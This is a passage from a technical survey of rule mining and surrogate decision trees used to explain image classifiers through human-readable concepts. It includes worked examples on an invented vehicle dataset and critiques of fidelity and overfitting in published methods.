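The vehicle example shows why this reduces repetition. Without any patterns, the best estimate is that each image has a 50% chance of being predicted "ambulance", so the 200 predictions have 200 bits of uncertainty. The pattern "stripe and light: 100% ambulance" determines the predictions for 60 images. Of the other 140 images, 40 are predicted "ambulance", so the estimate for each of the 140 falls to 29% and the total uncertainty drops to about 121 bits. Adding "stripe: 75% ambulance" as a second pattern would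 remove only another 1.5 bits, and adding "light: 81% ambulance" instead would remove 0.1. Apriori reports all three patterns, although the first contains nearly all of their information.

An interpretable decision set is a group of separate if-then rules. The method first collects candidate rules above a minimum support, then selects a group by balancing brevity, confidence and support, with weights that the user chooses. Those weights can change the result. As a simplified illustration, suppose a rule earns one point for each image it classifies the way the network did, loses one point for each image it gets wrong, and loses a fixed penalty for each concept it uses:

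| Rule for "ambulance" | Right minus wrong | Score with penalty 5 | Score with penalty 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 75 − 25 = 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Light | 65 − 15 = 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Stripe and light | 60 − 0 = 60 | 50 | 30 |

The combined rule ranks first with the small penalty and last with the large one, although the classifier is the same. Anyone who publishes a decision set should therefore report the weights they used and try a few others.

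Both methods have to evaluate many candidates, and Dadvar and colleagues found that they became very slow with more than 15 concepts. In one test on 1,500 photos of rooms, discarding rare concepts left five of the original ten. This cut the running time for decision sets from 541 seconds to 2, and the patterns stayed the same.

POEM then merges the patterns from its methods and ranks them by support × confidence² / size², where size is the number of concepts. This formula strongly favours short patterns. Using POEM's definition of support, "stripe" would score 0.28, "light" 0.26 and "stripe and light" only 0.08, despite its perfect confidence. Single concepts such as "bed" for bedrooms and "tile" for kitchens rank high in POEM's results, probably partly because of this formula.

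### Rules over unnamed filters

Rule mining doesn't require named concepts. In *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions* (2023), Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas mined combinations of filters, then looked at what those filters responded to. For each image, they computed a heatmap and extracted the patches with the highest values. They blacked out these patches one at a time until the class score hardly changed from one patch to the next. For each patch they kept, they recorded the predicted class and which 5, 10 or 25 filters had the highest total activation inside it.

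They then searched these records with Eclat, which finds the same frequent sets as Apriori but does so by intersecting lists of the records that contain each item. Their networks distinguished the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so a rule for one class could have a support of only about 0.001 over the whole collection. They therefore mined each class separately with a minimum support of 0.5 and calculated the overall support afterwards. For each class, they kept the ten rules with the highest product of support and confidence.

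Some of the resulting filter groups made sense. In ResNet50, filters 1583 and 1634 occurred together in rules for Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes and two other dog breeds. Another group responded mostly to patches showing a fish, but also to two patches from ambulance photos. As with ACE, a person still has to interpret the patches.

Meynen and colleagues tested whether the filters mattered by switching off those in each class's rules and measuring the network's accuracy on that class. For the VGG16 network, switching off an average of 10.2 filters per class reduced accuracy from 71.6% to 45.7%, while switching off ten random filters reduced it only to 71.4%. The network's accuracy clearly depends on the mined filters, but this experiment doesn't measure how often the rules give the same prediction as the network.

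The experiment also doesn't show that rule mining finds the most important filters. An earlier method reduced accuracy to 50.5% by switching off 5.4 filters per class, while a version of the new method switched off more filters, 6.8 per class, and reduced it only to 55.2%.

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) turned filters into logical rules in *ERIC*, using a procedure that Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) explain in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*. For each image, ERIC adds up the absolute activations of a filter and marks the filter as true if the total is above the filter's average over the training images, and false otherwise. A decision tree then learns to predict the network's output from these values, and each path through the tree becomes a rule that joins its conditions with AND.

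In such a rule, "NOT stripe filter" means that the filter responded less than its average across the images, so the image may still contain a stripe. If a filter's totals in four images are 1, 1, 1 and 9, the average is 3 and the filter is true only in the last image. If the totals are 7, 8, 9 and 10, the average is 8.5 and the filter is false in the first two images, although it responds strongly in all four.

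Townsend and colleagues found that the accuracy of their rules correlated with the accuracy of the original network. Their method lost some information, especially when it chained together approximations of several layers. Ngan and colleagues later applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a network that classified faces as male or female, with at most three conditions per rule. The network was 93.0% accurate and the rules were 87.3% accurate. The rules gave the same prediction as the network on 91.1% of images, a measure called fidelity.

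An explanation needs high fidelity more than high accuracy. If all three figures come from the same images, the rules were wrong and the network right on about 7.3% of them, and the rules were right and the network wrong on about 1.6%. That 1.6% raises the rules' accuracy, but the rules still fail to explain the network on those images. The researchers had trained this network with a technique that ties each class to a few filters, so an ordinary network might be harder to summarise in such short rules.

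### Rules with exceptions

Some patterns are easier to state as a general rule with exceptions. NeSyFOLD, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, learns such rules, called default rules. For the vehicle images, one could be "ambulance if there is a stripe, unless there is no light", with "van" predicted for all other images.

One way to learn such a rule is to start with one that uses only the stripe and examine its mistakes. "Ambulance if stripe, otherwise van" agrees with the classifier on 150 of the 200 images. Its mistakes include 25 striped vans without a light. Adding an exception that predicts van when a striped vehicle has no light corrects all 25 but turns 15 correct ambulance predictions into mistakes. Agreement rises to 160 images, a fidelity of 0.80. No rule that uses only stripes and lights can do better, because the classifier's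 predictions vary among images with the same two values.

The default makes the rule short, but it also assigns a class to images about which the table has very little information. The 80 images with neither a stripe nor a light all get the prediction "van", although the classifier labelled 20 of them "ambulance". The table lacks whatever concept distinguishes those 20, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the absence of stripes and lights explains the "van" predictions.

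ERIC builds its rules from convolutional filters, which standard vision transformers don't have in their main layers. NeSyViT, a newer extension of NeSyFOLD, therefore adds a sparse concept layer to a vision transformer and learns rules from the layer's entries, only a few of which are active for each image. The rules describe this modified network and not necessarily the original transformer.

### Rules about where concepts are

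None of these rules captures how the concepts are arranged. In one dataset of artificial pictures, some faces have the eyes, nose and mouth in their natural places and others have them swapped. Every picture contains all three features, so all rows of a concept table would be identical, and no rule over those rows could separate the two classes.

*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called CoReX, which treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as a concept. It traces the class score back through the filters to find which ones contributed and where, and keeps those above a relevance threshold. It then draws an outline around each remaining concept and records how the outlines relate, including their relative direction, their distance apart and whether they overlap. If necessary, a person names the concepts by looking at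 the images in which each one contributed most.

The rules come from inductive logic programming, which learns logical statements from examples and background facts. For a network that separates teapots from vases, the positive examples are the images the network classified as teapots. A program called Aleph picks one of them and collects all the background facts about it, such as "has a handle", "has a spout" and "the spout is to the right of the handle". It then searches for a shorter version of this description that fits many teapots and few or no vases, and keeps it as a rule. It sets aside the teapots that the rule covers and repeats the process with the rest.

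One rule classifies an image as a teapot if the spout is to the right of the handle. It fails for teapots that face the other way, so those need another rule. Each rule covers only a subgroup of teapots, and no single rule defines the class.

The reported fidelity ranged from 0.986 to 1.000 across ten experiments in 2024, but the researchers apparently calculated it on the same images from which Aleph learned the rules. They called these "test" images because the network hadn't been trained on them. When Aleph can't generalise a positive example, it adds that example to the rule set as an individual case, so a high score on those images is partly guaranteed. Applying the finished rules to new images would be a better test.

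Finzel and colleagues also switched off filters in the network. For the rearranged faces, the network's F1 score on the training images stayed at 0.99 when they switched off 164 filters that CoReX had classed as irrelevant, but fell to 0.30 when they also switched off the 44 filters that appeared in the rules. This is good evidence that those 44 filters matter, although a comparison with 44 other relevant filters would show whether the rules contained the most important ones.

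For teapots and vases, however, switching off the ten filters in the rules did not change the F1 score of 1.00. The network could evidently classify these images without the concepts in the rules, even though the rules agreed with it on 99.7% of them. Other filters may carry the same information.

CoReX also lets users forbid a concept they consider wrong. In an experiment on photos of faces, one rule used an artefact at the edge of the picture. After the researchers excluded the artefact, Aleph found new rules that covered all the previous examples except one unusual photo. They considered this desirable. But the exclusion changed only the rules, not the network. If the network relied on the artefact for that photo, the original rule was the better explanation.

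### Errors in the concepts

A rule can have excellent scores and still name the wrong concept. In Dadvar and colleagues' version of CNN2DT, for example, the wrong labels "bus" and "toilet" also ended up in the patterns. If a filter responds to cups but is labelled "toilet", the rule "if toilet, then coffee shop" has the same support, confidence and lift as the correct rule about cups. These scores depend only on the ones and zeros in the column, so someone has to look at the matching images to find a wrong label.

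Errors in the column's values change the scores, sometimes enough to turn a positive association into a negative one. Suppose annotators miss the flashing light in 12 of the 60 vehicle images that have both a stripe and a light. "If stripe and light, then ambulance" still has a confidence of 1.00, but its support falls from 0.30 to 0.24, so Apriori discards it if the minimum support is 0.25. The 12 images are now recorded as having a stripe and no light, and that group grows from 40 images to 52. The classifier still predicts "van" for only 25 images in the group, so the lift of "if stripe and no light, then van" falls from 1.25 to 0.96.

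Longer rules lose more support when annotators miss concepts. If annotators independently miss each concept in 20% of the images where it occurs, a rule with three concepts keeps about half its support (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

CoReX had a similar problem with one teapot. The network classified it correctly, but the spout was not among the most relevant concepts for that image, so CoReX left it out of the facts. The best rule required a spout and therefore failed on this image. The mismatch could be useful, since the network may have recognised the teapot by something else, but it could also mean that the relevance threshold was too high.

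### Rules proposed by language models

Recent systems use a large language model to write the rules, which introduces another kind of error. If the model is given only the class names, its rules may include things that no image shows. In *Concept-RuleNet*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe a rule for identifying basophils, a type of white blood cell, in microscope images. The rule included "presence of allergic response". Basophils are involved in allergic responses, but the response isn't visible in the image.

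Concept-RuleNet reduces this problem by first having a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, list what is visible in a sample of training images. A language model then writes rules based on those lists. Sinha and colleagues report up to 50% fewer invented concepts in the rules. To apply a rule to a new image, a vision-language model gives each concept a score, and the lowest of these becomes the rule's score. The system then combines the best rule's score with the original classifier's probability:

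final score = (1 − λ) × classifier + λ × rule.

In their example, the classifier gives "basophil" a probability of 0.48 and the rule gives it 0.95. With λ = 0.5, the final score would be about 0.72. The rules help make a new prediction, so they do not explain why the classifier gave 0.48.

*Think-Verify-Revise* (Afshari, Basci and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the proposed rules. A vision-language model proposes rules from a few labelled images, a trainable logic network tests them, and the vision-language model uses the failures to propose new ones. The method matched or outperformed earlier methods that combine neural networks with logic. However, the rules are learned from true labels, so they describe the task rather than any particular classifier.

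## Decision trees trained to imitate the classifier

A decision tree sorts every image into exactly one group through a series of yes-or-no questions about concepts, such as whether the image contains a flashing light. Association rules, by contrast, can overlap, and some images may match none of them. Researchers can train the tree on the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. The tree is then called a surrogate, meaning a simple model that reproduces another model's predictions. This idea is much older than concept-based explanations, since Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN extracted trees from neural networks in 1995.

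### Growing a tree on the vehicle images

The usual algorithm, CART, starts with all the images in one group, called the root. It tries every concept column and splits the images by the one that makes the two new groups purest, then repeats the search inside each group. The standard measure is Gini impurity, which for a group with class shares p_1, …, p_K is

G = 1 − Σ_j p_j².

Gini impurity is the probability that two random draws from a group, with replacement, have different predicted classes. With two classes it simplifies to 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of the group in one class. It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

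In the invented vehicle example, the root has 100 images predicted A and 100 predicted V, so its impurity is 0.5. Splitting by light gives a group of 80 images with an impurity of 0.305 and a group of 120 with an impurity of 0.413. Their average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.370, which is 0.130 lower than at the root. A split by stripe would lower impurity by 0.125 and a split by blue sky by 0.005, so the tree splits by light first.

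The algorithm then looks for a second split. The example doesn't give the number of blue skies in each group, so only the stripe is available. Splitting by stripe lowers the impurity from 0.305 to 0.094 among the 80 images with a light, but only from 0.413 to 0.406 among the 120 without one.

Without a stopping rule, CART keeps splitting until every group is pure or no column can separate the images that remain. Analysts therefore limit the depth, which is the number of questions on the longest path, or require a minimum number of images per group or a minimum fall in impurity. Suppose each split has to lower the impurity of the whole table by at least 0.01. The stripe split in the group with a light affects 80 of the 200 images and lowers the total by 0.084, so it passes. The one in the other group lowers the total by only 0.004 and fails. The finished tree has three end groups, called leaves,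 and each leaf predicts its most common class:

| Leaf | Images | Predicted A by the classifier | Tree's prediction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and stripe | 60 | 60 | ambulance | 1.00 |
| Light, no stripe | 20 | 5 | van | 0.75 |
| No light | 120 | 35 | van | 0.71 |

With the first split alone, the tree matches the classifier on 150 images, a fidelity of 0.75. The second split raises this to 160 images, or 0.80. The path to the first leaf gives the rule "if light and stripe, then ambulance", which Apriori also found. The tree also produces rules for vans without added NOT columns, because every split has a "no" branch.

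Trees also work on columns of numbers. CART tries different thresholds for each column, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one in advance.

### Gini impurity and Cramér's V

The first split has a simple connection to typicality. Suppose a share q of the images contains a concept, and the classifier predicts "ambulance" for a share p₁ of those images, a share p₀ of the others and a share p overall. The fall in Gini impurity is then

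ΔG = 2q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)².

The square of Cramér's V for the same images is

V² = q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)² / (p(1 − p)),

and therefore

ΔG = 2p(1 − p) V².

For the light, this gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.51² ≈ 0.130. Since p is the same for every concept at the root, the tree always splits first on the concept with the highest V, so the first split adds no information to a ranking of single concepts by V.

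The second split can add information because the formula then applies within one branch. The stripe has a V of 0.50 over all 200 images, but 0.83 among the images with a light and 0.13 among those without one. The tree shows that the stripe is much more strongly associated with the prediction when there is also a light, which a list of single concepts can't show.

The formula covers two classes. With K equally common classes, ΔG = V²/K, so the tree still splits first on the concept with the highest V. With three or more classes of unequal size, V gives more weight to rare classes than Gini impurity does, so the two rankings can differ. Trees that use entropy instead of Gini impurity split first on the concept with the highest mutual information, which in the vehicle example is also the light.

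Trees therefore have the same difficulty as V with rare concepts. The blue star that appeared in 10 images, all predicted A, would lower the impurity by only 0.026, a fifth as much as the light. A minimum of 20 images per leaf would keep it out of the tree. CART can also miss concepts that matter only in combination. If no single concept lowers the impurity, a tree that requires each split to lower it by a minimum amount stops at the root.

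### Measuring fidelity

Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, measure fidelity as the share of images on which the surrogate and the classifier agree, as Ngan and colleagues did for rules. This share needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the fidelity of a tree with no splits, which predicts the same class for every image. In the vehicle example, that baseline is 0.50. If the classifier predicted "ambulance" for only 20 of the 200 images, a tree that always predicted "van" would have a fidelity of 0.90 without explaining anything.

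Overall fidelity can also hide low fidelity at individual leaves. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), a system for querying trees on tabular data, uses the fidelity of a single leaf, the estimated probability that the classifier makes the same prediction as that leaf. In the vehicle tree, the ambulance leaf has a fidelity of 1.00 and the van leaves have 0.75 and 0.71. Leaf fidelity shows how far to trust each of the tree's predictions, but not how many of the classifier's predictions the tree reproduces. The classifier agrees whenever the tree predicts "ambulance", but the tree reproduces only 60 of the classifier's 100 ambulance predictions and predicts "van" for the other 40. It reproduces all 100 of the classifier's van predictions.

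This kind of fidelity compares only the top predicted classes, so an ambulance prediction with a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one with 0.99. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) criticises two earlier measures for ignoring errors on the other class outputs. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), fidelity is the share of the variance in the classifier's output that the surrogate accounts for. Neither version measures how well the surrogate does the real task. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did. High fidelity doesn't establish faithfulness either, since a tree can match the classifier's predictions using concepts that the classifier ignores.

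### Filling the columns from inside the network

In *Visualizing Surrogate Decision Trees of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jia, Lin and colleagues present CNN2DT, a system that divides the network into a feature extractor and a classifier and grows a tree that imitates only the classifier. Each question in the tree is about the activation of one neuron in the extractor's output, and Network Dissection supplies the neuron's name. Jia and colleagues rejected trees that work directly on pixels, with questions such as whether the pixel at position (30, 40) is brighter than 200, because such trees become too large and their questions mean nothing to a reader.

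In their example, a network called VGG16 sorted small photos into ten classes with an accuracy of 89.5%. The tree had a fidelity of 75%, meaning that it disagreed with the network on 25% of the images, while the network itself was wrong on only 10.5%. This limits the tree's use for understanding the network's mistakes, because a path can explain a mistake only if the tree makes the same one. The neurons' names are another weak point, since some neurons respond to several concepts and others to nothing recognisable, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. A wrong name, like the "toilet" that Dadvar and colleagues found in their version of CNN2DT, makes a question in the tree misleading.

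The earlier *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2018) builds its tree from the bottom up. It starts by explaining each image of a class separately, in terms of filters that respond to object parts, and repeatedly merges similar explanations into more general ones. This produces a hierarchy of reasons for one class, from coarse to fine. Mutahar and Miller point out that the method requires retraining the whole network so that each filter detects one concept. The tree then explains the retrained network, which may differ from the original.

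In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) trained linear probes for around 200 concepts on the activations of ResNet50, using over 60,000 images with labelled objects, materials and colours. They discarded probes with an accuracy below 0.75. Next, they retrained only the network's final layer to distinguish flowers, dogs, cars and people, recorded which concepts the probes detected in each image, and trained a decision tree to predict the network's output from those concepts. A tree with a maximum depth of 5 agreed with the network 91.3% of the time. In this tree, a wheel indicated "car", and an eyebrow without a wheel indicated "person".

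Those four classes look very different, so many sets of concepts could probably separate them. The probes' detections can also be wrong more often than their accuracy suggests. Chyung and colleagues trained each probe on equal numbers of images with and without the concept, and the average accuracy at the best layer was 0.844. If such a probe is equally accurate on both kinds of image, and only 10% of the images in the new task contain the concept, it correctly marks the concept in 8.4% of all images and wrongly marks it in 14.0%. A question labelled "wheel" could therefore send mostly images without wheels down its "yes" branch and still help the tree match the network. Looking at a sample of the images in each branch would reveal this.

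### A tree for one image

CNN2DT and the trees of Chyung and colleagues cover a whole dataset. *Towards Automated Concept-based Decision Tree Explanations for CNNs* (Elshawi, Sherif and Sakr, 2021) introduced ACDTE, which grows a separate tree for each image it explains. From 1,000 randomly chosen images, ACDTE picks the 100 whose activations are closest to those of the image being explained. It cuts these 100 images into segments, clusters the segments into concepts much as ACE does, and trains a probe for each concept. Finally, it grows a tree on the network's predictions for the 100 images.

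In one example, ResNet50 classified a photo as a coast, and the decision tree's path was "mountain, sea". The decision tree also suggests counterfactuals, which are changes that would lead to a different prediction. To find them, ACDTE searches the paths to other classes for the one with the fewest conditions that the photo doesn't meet. For the coast photo, a mountain without a sea led to "snowy mountain" if the scene contained a tree and to "highway" if it didn't. These counterfactuals describe the surrogate, and confirming them for ResNet50 would require removing the sea from the photo and running the network again.

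Trees of depth 10 had an average fidelity (F1 score) of 0.87 and matched the network on the explained image in 91% of cases. The 0.87 is weak evidence because Elshawi and colleagues measured it on the same 100 images they used to grow each tree. A tree of depth 10 can have up to 1,024 leaves, so it could nearly memorise 100 images. The 91% is better evidence because the explained images came from a different dataset. But many of the 100 neighbours probably have the same predicted class as the explained image, so a tree with no splits might also score well. Reporting the score of such a tree would have settled this.

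The team also showed 30 people a photo with its prediction and four concepts, ACDTE's top concept and three random ones. On average, 85% chose ACDTE's concept as the one that contributed most. This shows the explanations are plausible, but people would probably link the sea with a coast regardless of what the network uses.

### Trees compared with weighted sums

The main alternative to a tree is a linear surrogate, which multiplies each concept's value by a weight and adds up the results. Mutahar and Miller compared the two on photos of bird species. Their system, TreeICE, finds concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation, as CRAFT does, and gives each image an average score for each concept. The linear surrogate came from ICE, an earlier system that uses the same kind of concepts.

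Averaged over tests with 4 to 14 species and 5 to 30 concepts, the tree had a fidelity of 78.7% and the linear model 88.9%. The comparison favours the linear model because ResNet50 averages the activations after its last convolutional layer and computes a weighted sum for each class. The linear model reuses those weights, while the tree has to approximate the sums with yes-or-no splits on one activation at a time. If a network predicts "ambulance" whenever the stripe and light activations add up to more than 1, a linear model needs one equation, but a tree needs many splits to approximate the same boundary. The tree did better when there were too few concepts. With five concepts and many species, the linear model's fidelity fell to 20% or less, while the tree's stayed above 50%.

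People understood the network better with trees than with linear explanations. Mutahar and Miller gave 70 crowd workers one of the two and asked them to predict which of four species the network would choose for each of six photos. Workers with trees were right 74.7% of the time and those with linear explanations 62.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The tree group also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 3.9 out of 5 against 3.3, and took about the same time.

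The difference in correct predictions had a one-sided p-value of 0.02 (about 0.045 two-sided), so the evidence isn't especially strong. The study also used only four species at a time, and both surrogates had their highest fidelity with four or fewer. The result suggests that a readable surrogate can be more useful than one with higher fidelity, but the study didn't test this with fourteen species, where the tree would be larger and less accurate.

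Mutahar and Miller note that TreeICE can also learn from the true labels, in which case the tree replaces the original network as a classifier instead of explaining it.

### Choosing concepts by their effect first

All these trees split on concepts associated with the network's output, which may include concepts that have no effect on it. In *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation* (2021), Singla, Wallace and colleagues tried to filter out such concepts before growing a tree. They studied a network that diagnoses chest X-rays and took their concepts from the accompanying radiology reports, so radiologists did not have to annotate the images. For each concept, they used sparse regression to find the few hidden units that best indicated it.

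They then used mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. A generative model first alters an X-ray x into a version x′ that reverses the diagnosis. The next step gives the concept's units the values they have for x′ and keeps all the other units at their values for x. If V_k stands for the concept's units, R_k for the others and Φ₂ for the rest of the network, the indirect effect is the average of

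Φ₂(V_k(x′), R_k(x)) / Φ₂(V_k(x), R_k(x)) − 1.

If changing only the units for the heart's outline raises the score for an enlarged heart from 0.40 to 0.50, the indirect effect for that X-ray is 0.25. A concept whose units have no influence on the diagnosis has an indirect effect of zero, even if it correlates strongly with the diagnosis.

Singla and colleagues ranked the concepts by this effect and grew shallow trees from the highest-ranked ones, using entropy to choose the splits. As they added concepts, recall rose and then fell, a decline they attribute to noise from the less relevant concepts. Recall is the share of positive cases that the tree identifies. A tree that labeled every patient as having an enlarged heart would have perfect recall, so recall can't replace fidelity.

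TCAV, a simpler method, selected the same ten concepts as the mediation analysis but in a different order, so filtering concepts by mediation made little difference on this task. The filter would matter more for a network with concepts that are strongly associated with the output but have no effect on it. Even then, the tree chooses its splits and thresholds by association, so the filter supports the choice of concepts more than the path a patient's X-ray follows through the tree.

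### Depth and readability

Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 5 has at most 32 and one of depth 10 has at most 1,024. Chyung et al. and Mutahar and Miller both found that agreement or accuracy improved little beyond a depth of 10. A tree that deep is too large to read as a whole, although a person can still follow a single path.

How large a tree must be to imitate a classifier depends on the task. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019), trees needed over 5,500 nodes to imitate a classifier of Amazon reviews with 85% fidelity. For a network of the same design that sorted scientific papers, trees with 363 and 565 nodes reached 89% fidelity. These were text classifiers, but image tasks probably vary in a similar way. If the tree needs thousands of nodes, there may be no readable tree that describes the classifier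 well.

Instead of reading a large tree, a user can query it with REASONX by specifying only some of the features and asking which predictions remain possible. The vehicle tree always predicts "van" for an image without a light. If the user specifies only that the image has a light, both predictions remain possible because the result also depends on the stripe. State and colleagues built REASONX for tabular data, and an image-by-concept table has the same form. They stress that its answers apply to the original classifier only if the tree's fidelity is high.

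Another option is to shorten the explanation of each image. For an image with a light and no stripe, the vehicle tree's path contains two conditions, but the light is irrelevant because the tree predicts "van" whenever there is no stripe. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a set of concepts that guarantees the prediction if they stay unchanged, and that loses this guarantee if any concept is removed from the set. A contrastive explanation is a similarly minimal set whose change is enough to alter the prediction. In this example, the stripe alone is both. The paper applies these definitions to the last part of the vision model itself, so it doesn't need a surrogate tree.

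Some concept trees are not surrogates for a classifier. *COCO-Tree* (2025), for example, builds a hierarchy of concepts to help a vision-language model reason about an image.

### Correlated concepts and unstable trees

Small changes in the data can produce a different tree. In the vehicle example, the light reduces impurity by only 0.005 more than the stripe does. If annotators had marked a stripe in one more image predicted A and one fewer predicted V, the stripe would have reduced impurity by 0.135 and become the first split. The new tree would test for the light only when there is a stripe. It would still predict "ambulance" only for images with both, but a reader might conclude that the classifier relies mainly on stripes. If 200 images were repeatedly drawn at random from the table, with replacement, the stripe would come first in roughly 45% of the samples.

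Strongly correlated concepts can also mask one another, as they do in conditional tests. Once a tree has split SECA's stamped photos by "hour", it may not include "minute" at all, even if the classifier uses it, whereas a list of V values would show both.

CNN2DT had this kind of instability. Mutahar and Miller note that the structure of its trees changed with the number of training images, and *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) also describes them as too sensitive to the training data. Local trees have another source of variation. ACDTE selects neighbours from 1,000 random images, so explaining the same photo twice could give two different trees. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* measures regularity, which is high when similar inputs get similar explanations. Reporting it for ACDTE would show how much a single tree can be trusted.

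### SECA's overfitted tree

Balayn and colleagues trained a decision tree on their table of pedestrians, which had 78 visual elements and only 300 rows. The first split, on long hair, matched the results of their statistical tests. Further down, background elements seemed as important as ears or necks, although the other methods had ranked ears and necks higher. One branch predicted "male" if the image had no "long", "ear", "background", "black" or "road". It covered 25 images and was right for 24 of them.

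This is less convincing than it looks because so many branches were possible. There are about 676 million ways to choose five of the 78 elements and require each to be present or absent. CART tries only a small fraction of these, but it picks the best column at every step, and the groups get smaller with each split. If 78 independent concepts were all unrelated to the predictions, the largest V among them would still exceed 0.15 about half the time in 300 images. In a branch with 40 images, that threshold rises to roughly 0.41, so a split deep in the tree can look as strong as a real association at the top.

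Balayn and colleagues recognised the overfitting and cited the tree's low importance scores as confirmation. A concept's importance score is usually its share of the total fall in impurity. On the version of the task where the men face forwards and the women face away, "long" scored 0.275 and the other listed concepts scored between 0.02 and 0.06. The published list of tree concepts doesn't include "hair", which is puzzling because "hair" had a V between 0.6 and 0.7 on this version and "long" had one between 0.4 and 0.6. A tree grown on the same columns with Gini impurity should have split on "hair" first. The two analyses may have used different images or settings.

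They advise taking single concepts only from the first levels of the tree when data are scarce, and taking rules only from accurate branches, considering how many images each one covers. The first part is sensible, but the second is less safe because overfitting produces high accuracy on the images used to grow the tree.

### What pruning, new images and repeated sampling can fix

Pruning removes splits that don't improve the tree enough. A common method adds a penalty for each leaf to the number of disagreements with the classifier and keeps the version with the lowest total:

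| Vehicle tree | Disagreements | Total with penalty 5 | Total with penalty 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 100 | 105 | 115 |
| Light | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Light, then stripe if there is a light | 40 | 55 | 85 |
| Light, then stripe in both branches | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The smaller penalty removes the useless fourth leaf. The larger one also removes the split on the stripe, and so loses the combination that best describes the ambulance predictions. Pruning can remove many splits that arose by chance, but the analyst needs a way to choose the penalty.

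To measure held-out fidelity, the analyst grows the tree on some of the images and checks how often it agrees with the classifier on the rest. A branch that exists only by chance will usually do worse on the new images. With 300 images, one could grow the tree on 200 and test it on 100, but a measured fidelity of 0.80 would then have a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. Cross-validation makes better use of a small table by repeating the process so that each image is used for testing once. If the analyst uses these scores to choose the depth or the penalty, the final fidelity estimate should come from images not used for that choice.

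Checking a single branch takes more data. A branch that covers 25 of 300 images would cover about eight of 100 test images, too few to distinguish 96% accuracy from 80%. Balayn and colleagues had annotated 800 images per task for their study of annotation costs, so a larger test would have been possible.

To address instability, the analyst resamples the images many times, grows a tree on each sample, and counts how often each concept appears in the first two levels. For the vehicle images, light and stripe would alternate at the root, but both would appear in nearly every tree. Reporting those frequencies would stop a reader from attaching much importance to which of the two concepts comes first.

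Combining many trees into one surrogate can also raise fidelity, but then nobody can read it as a single set of questions. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) uses such an ensemble to relate regions of retinal photographs to a model's confidence in a concept. This is reasonable because the user doesn't have to read the trees.

None of these techniques can separate two concepts that always occur together. If the hour and the minutes always appear together in the photos, their columns are identical, and the tree's choice between them is arbitrary. To find out which one the classifier uses, someone has to remove the hour or the minutes from the photos and run the classifier again.

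## What tests, rules and trees each find on the same data

In the invented vehicle example, the statistical tests, Apriori and the decision tree all single out the combination of a stripe and a light. It has the highest Cramér's V (0.65), its rule has a confidence of 1.00, and it forms the only leaf in which the tree predicts "ambulance". But the methods measure different things: a test shows whether an association is stronger than would be likely by chance, a rule's confidence shows how often images with a combination get a given prediction, and a tree shows how few questions are needed to reproduce most of the predictions.

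The difference matters for the 40 images that have a stripe but no light. The classifier predicted "van" for 25 of them and "ambulance" for 15. A chi-square test on this group gives a p-value of 0.08, so the group has no significant association with either class. The rule "if stripe, then ambulance", which has a confidence of 0.75, also applies to these images. The tree sends them to the leaf without a light and predicts "van".

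The rule's confidence is misleading because it is an average over 100 striped images, 60 of which also have a light. The tree is right more often, but the leaf's fidelity of 0.71 is also an average, and the tree matches the classifier on only 62.5% of the striped images in that leaf.

### Better concepts or a better rule learner?

POEM has the most detailed comparison of rule learners on real images. Dadvar and colleagues explained two networks using photos from Places, a collection with 365 kinds of scene. A ResNet-18 separated kitchens, bedrooms and living rooms, and a VGG-16 separated coffee shops from restaurants. The team retrained only the final layer for these classes, using 70% of the photos, and explained the networks on the remaining 4,500 photos of rooms and about 3,000 of coffee shops and restaurants.

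They ran three learners on POEM's concepts: CART, explanation tables and interpretable decision sets. They also ran CART on the concepts from their version of CNN2DT. Each learner used minimum supports of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and for each setting they compared the same number of top patterns from every method. These are the averages over the six settings:

| Task | Learner | Concepts from | Concepts per pattern | Support | Confidence | Information gain |
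|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | CART | CNN2DT | 2.34 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 660 |
| Rooms | CART | POEM | 1.52 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 1,038 |
| Rooms | Explanation tables | POEM | 3.61 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 1,045 |
| Rooms | Decision sets | POEM | 1.88 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 1,044 |
| Coffee shop or restaurant | CART | CNN2DT | 3.25 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 62 |
| Coffee shop or restaurant | CART | POEM | 1.79 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 80 |
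| Coffee shop or restaurant | Explanation tables | POEM | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 103 |
| Coffee shop or restaurant | Decision sets | POEM | 2.97 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 82 |

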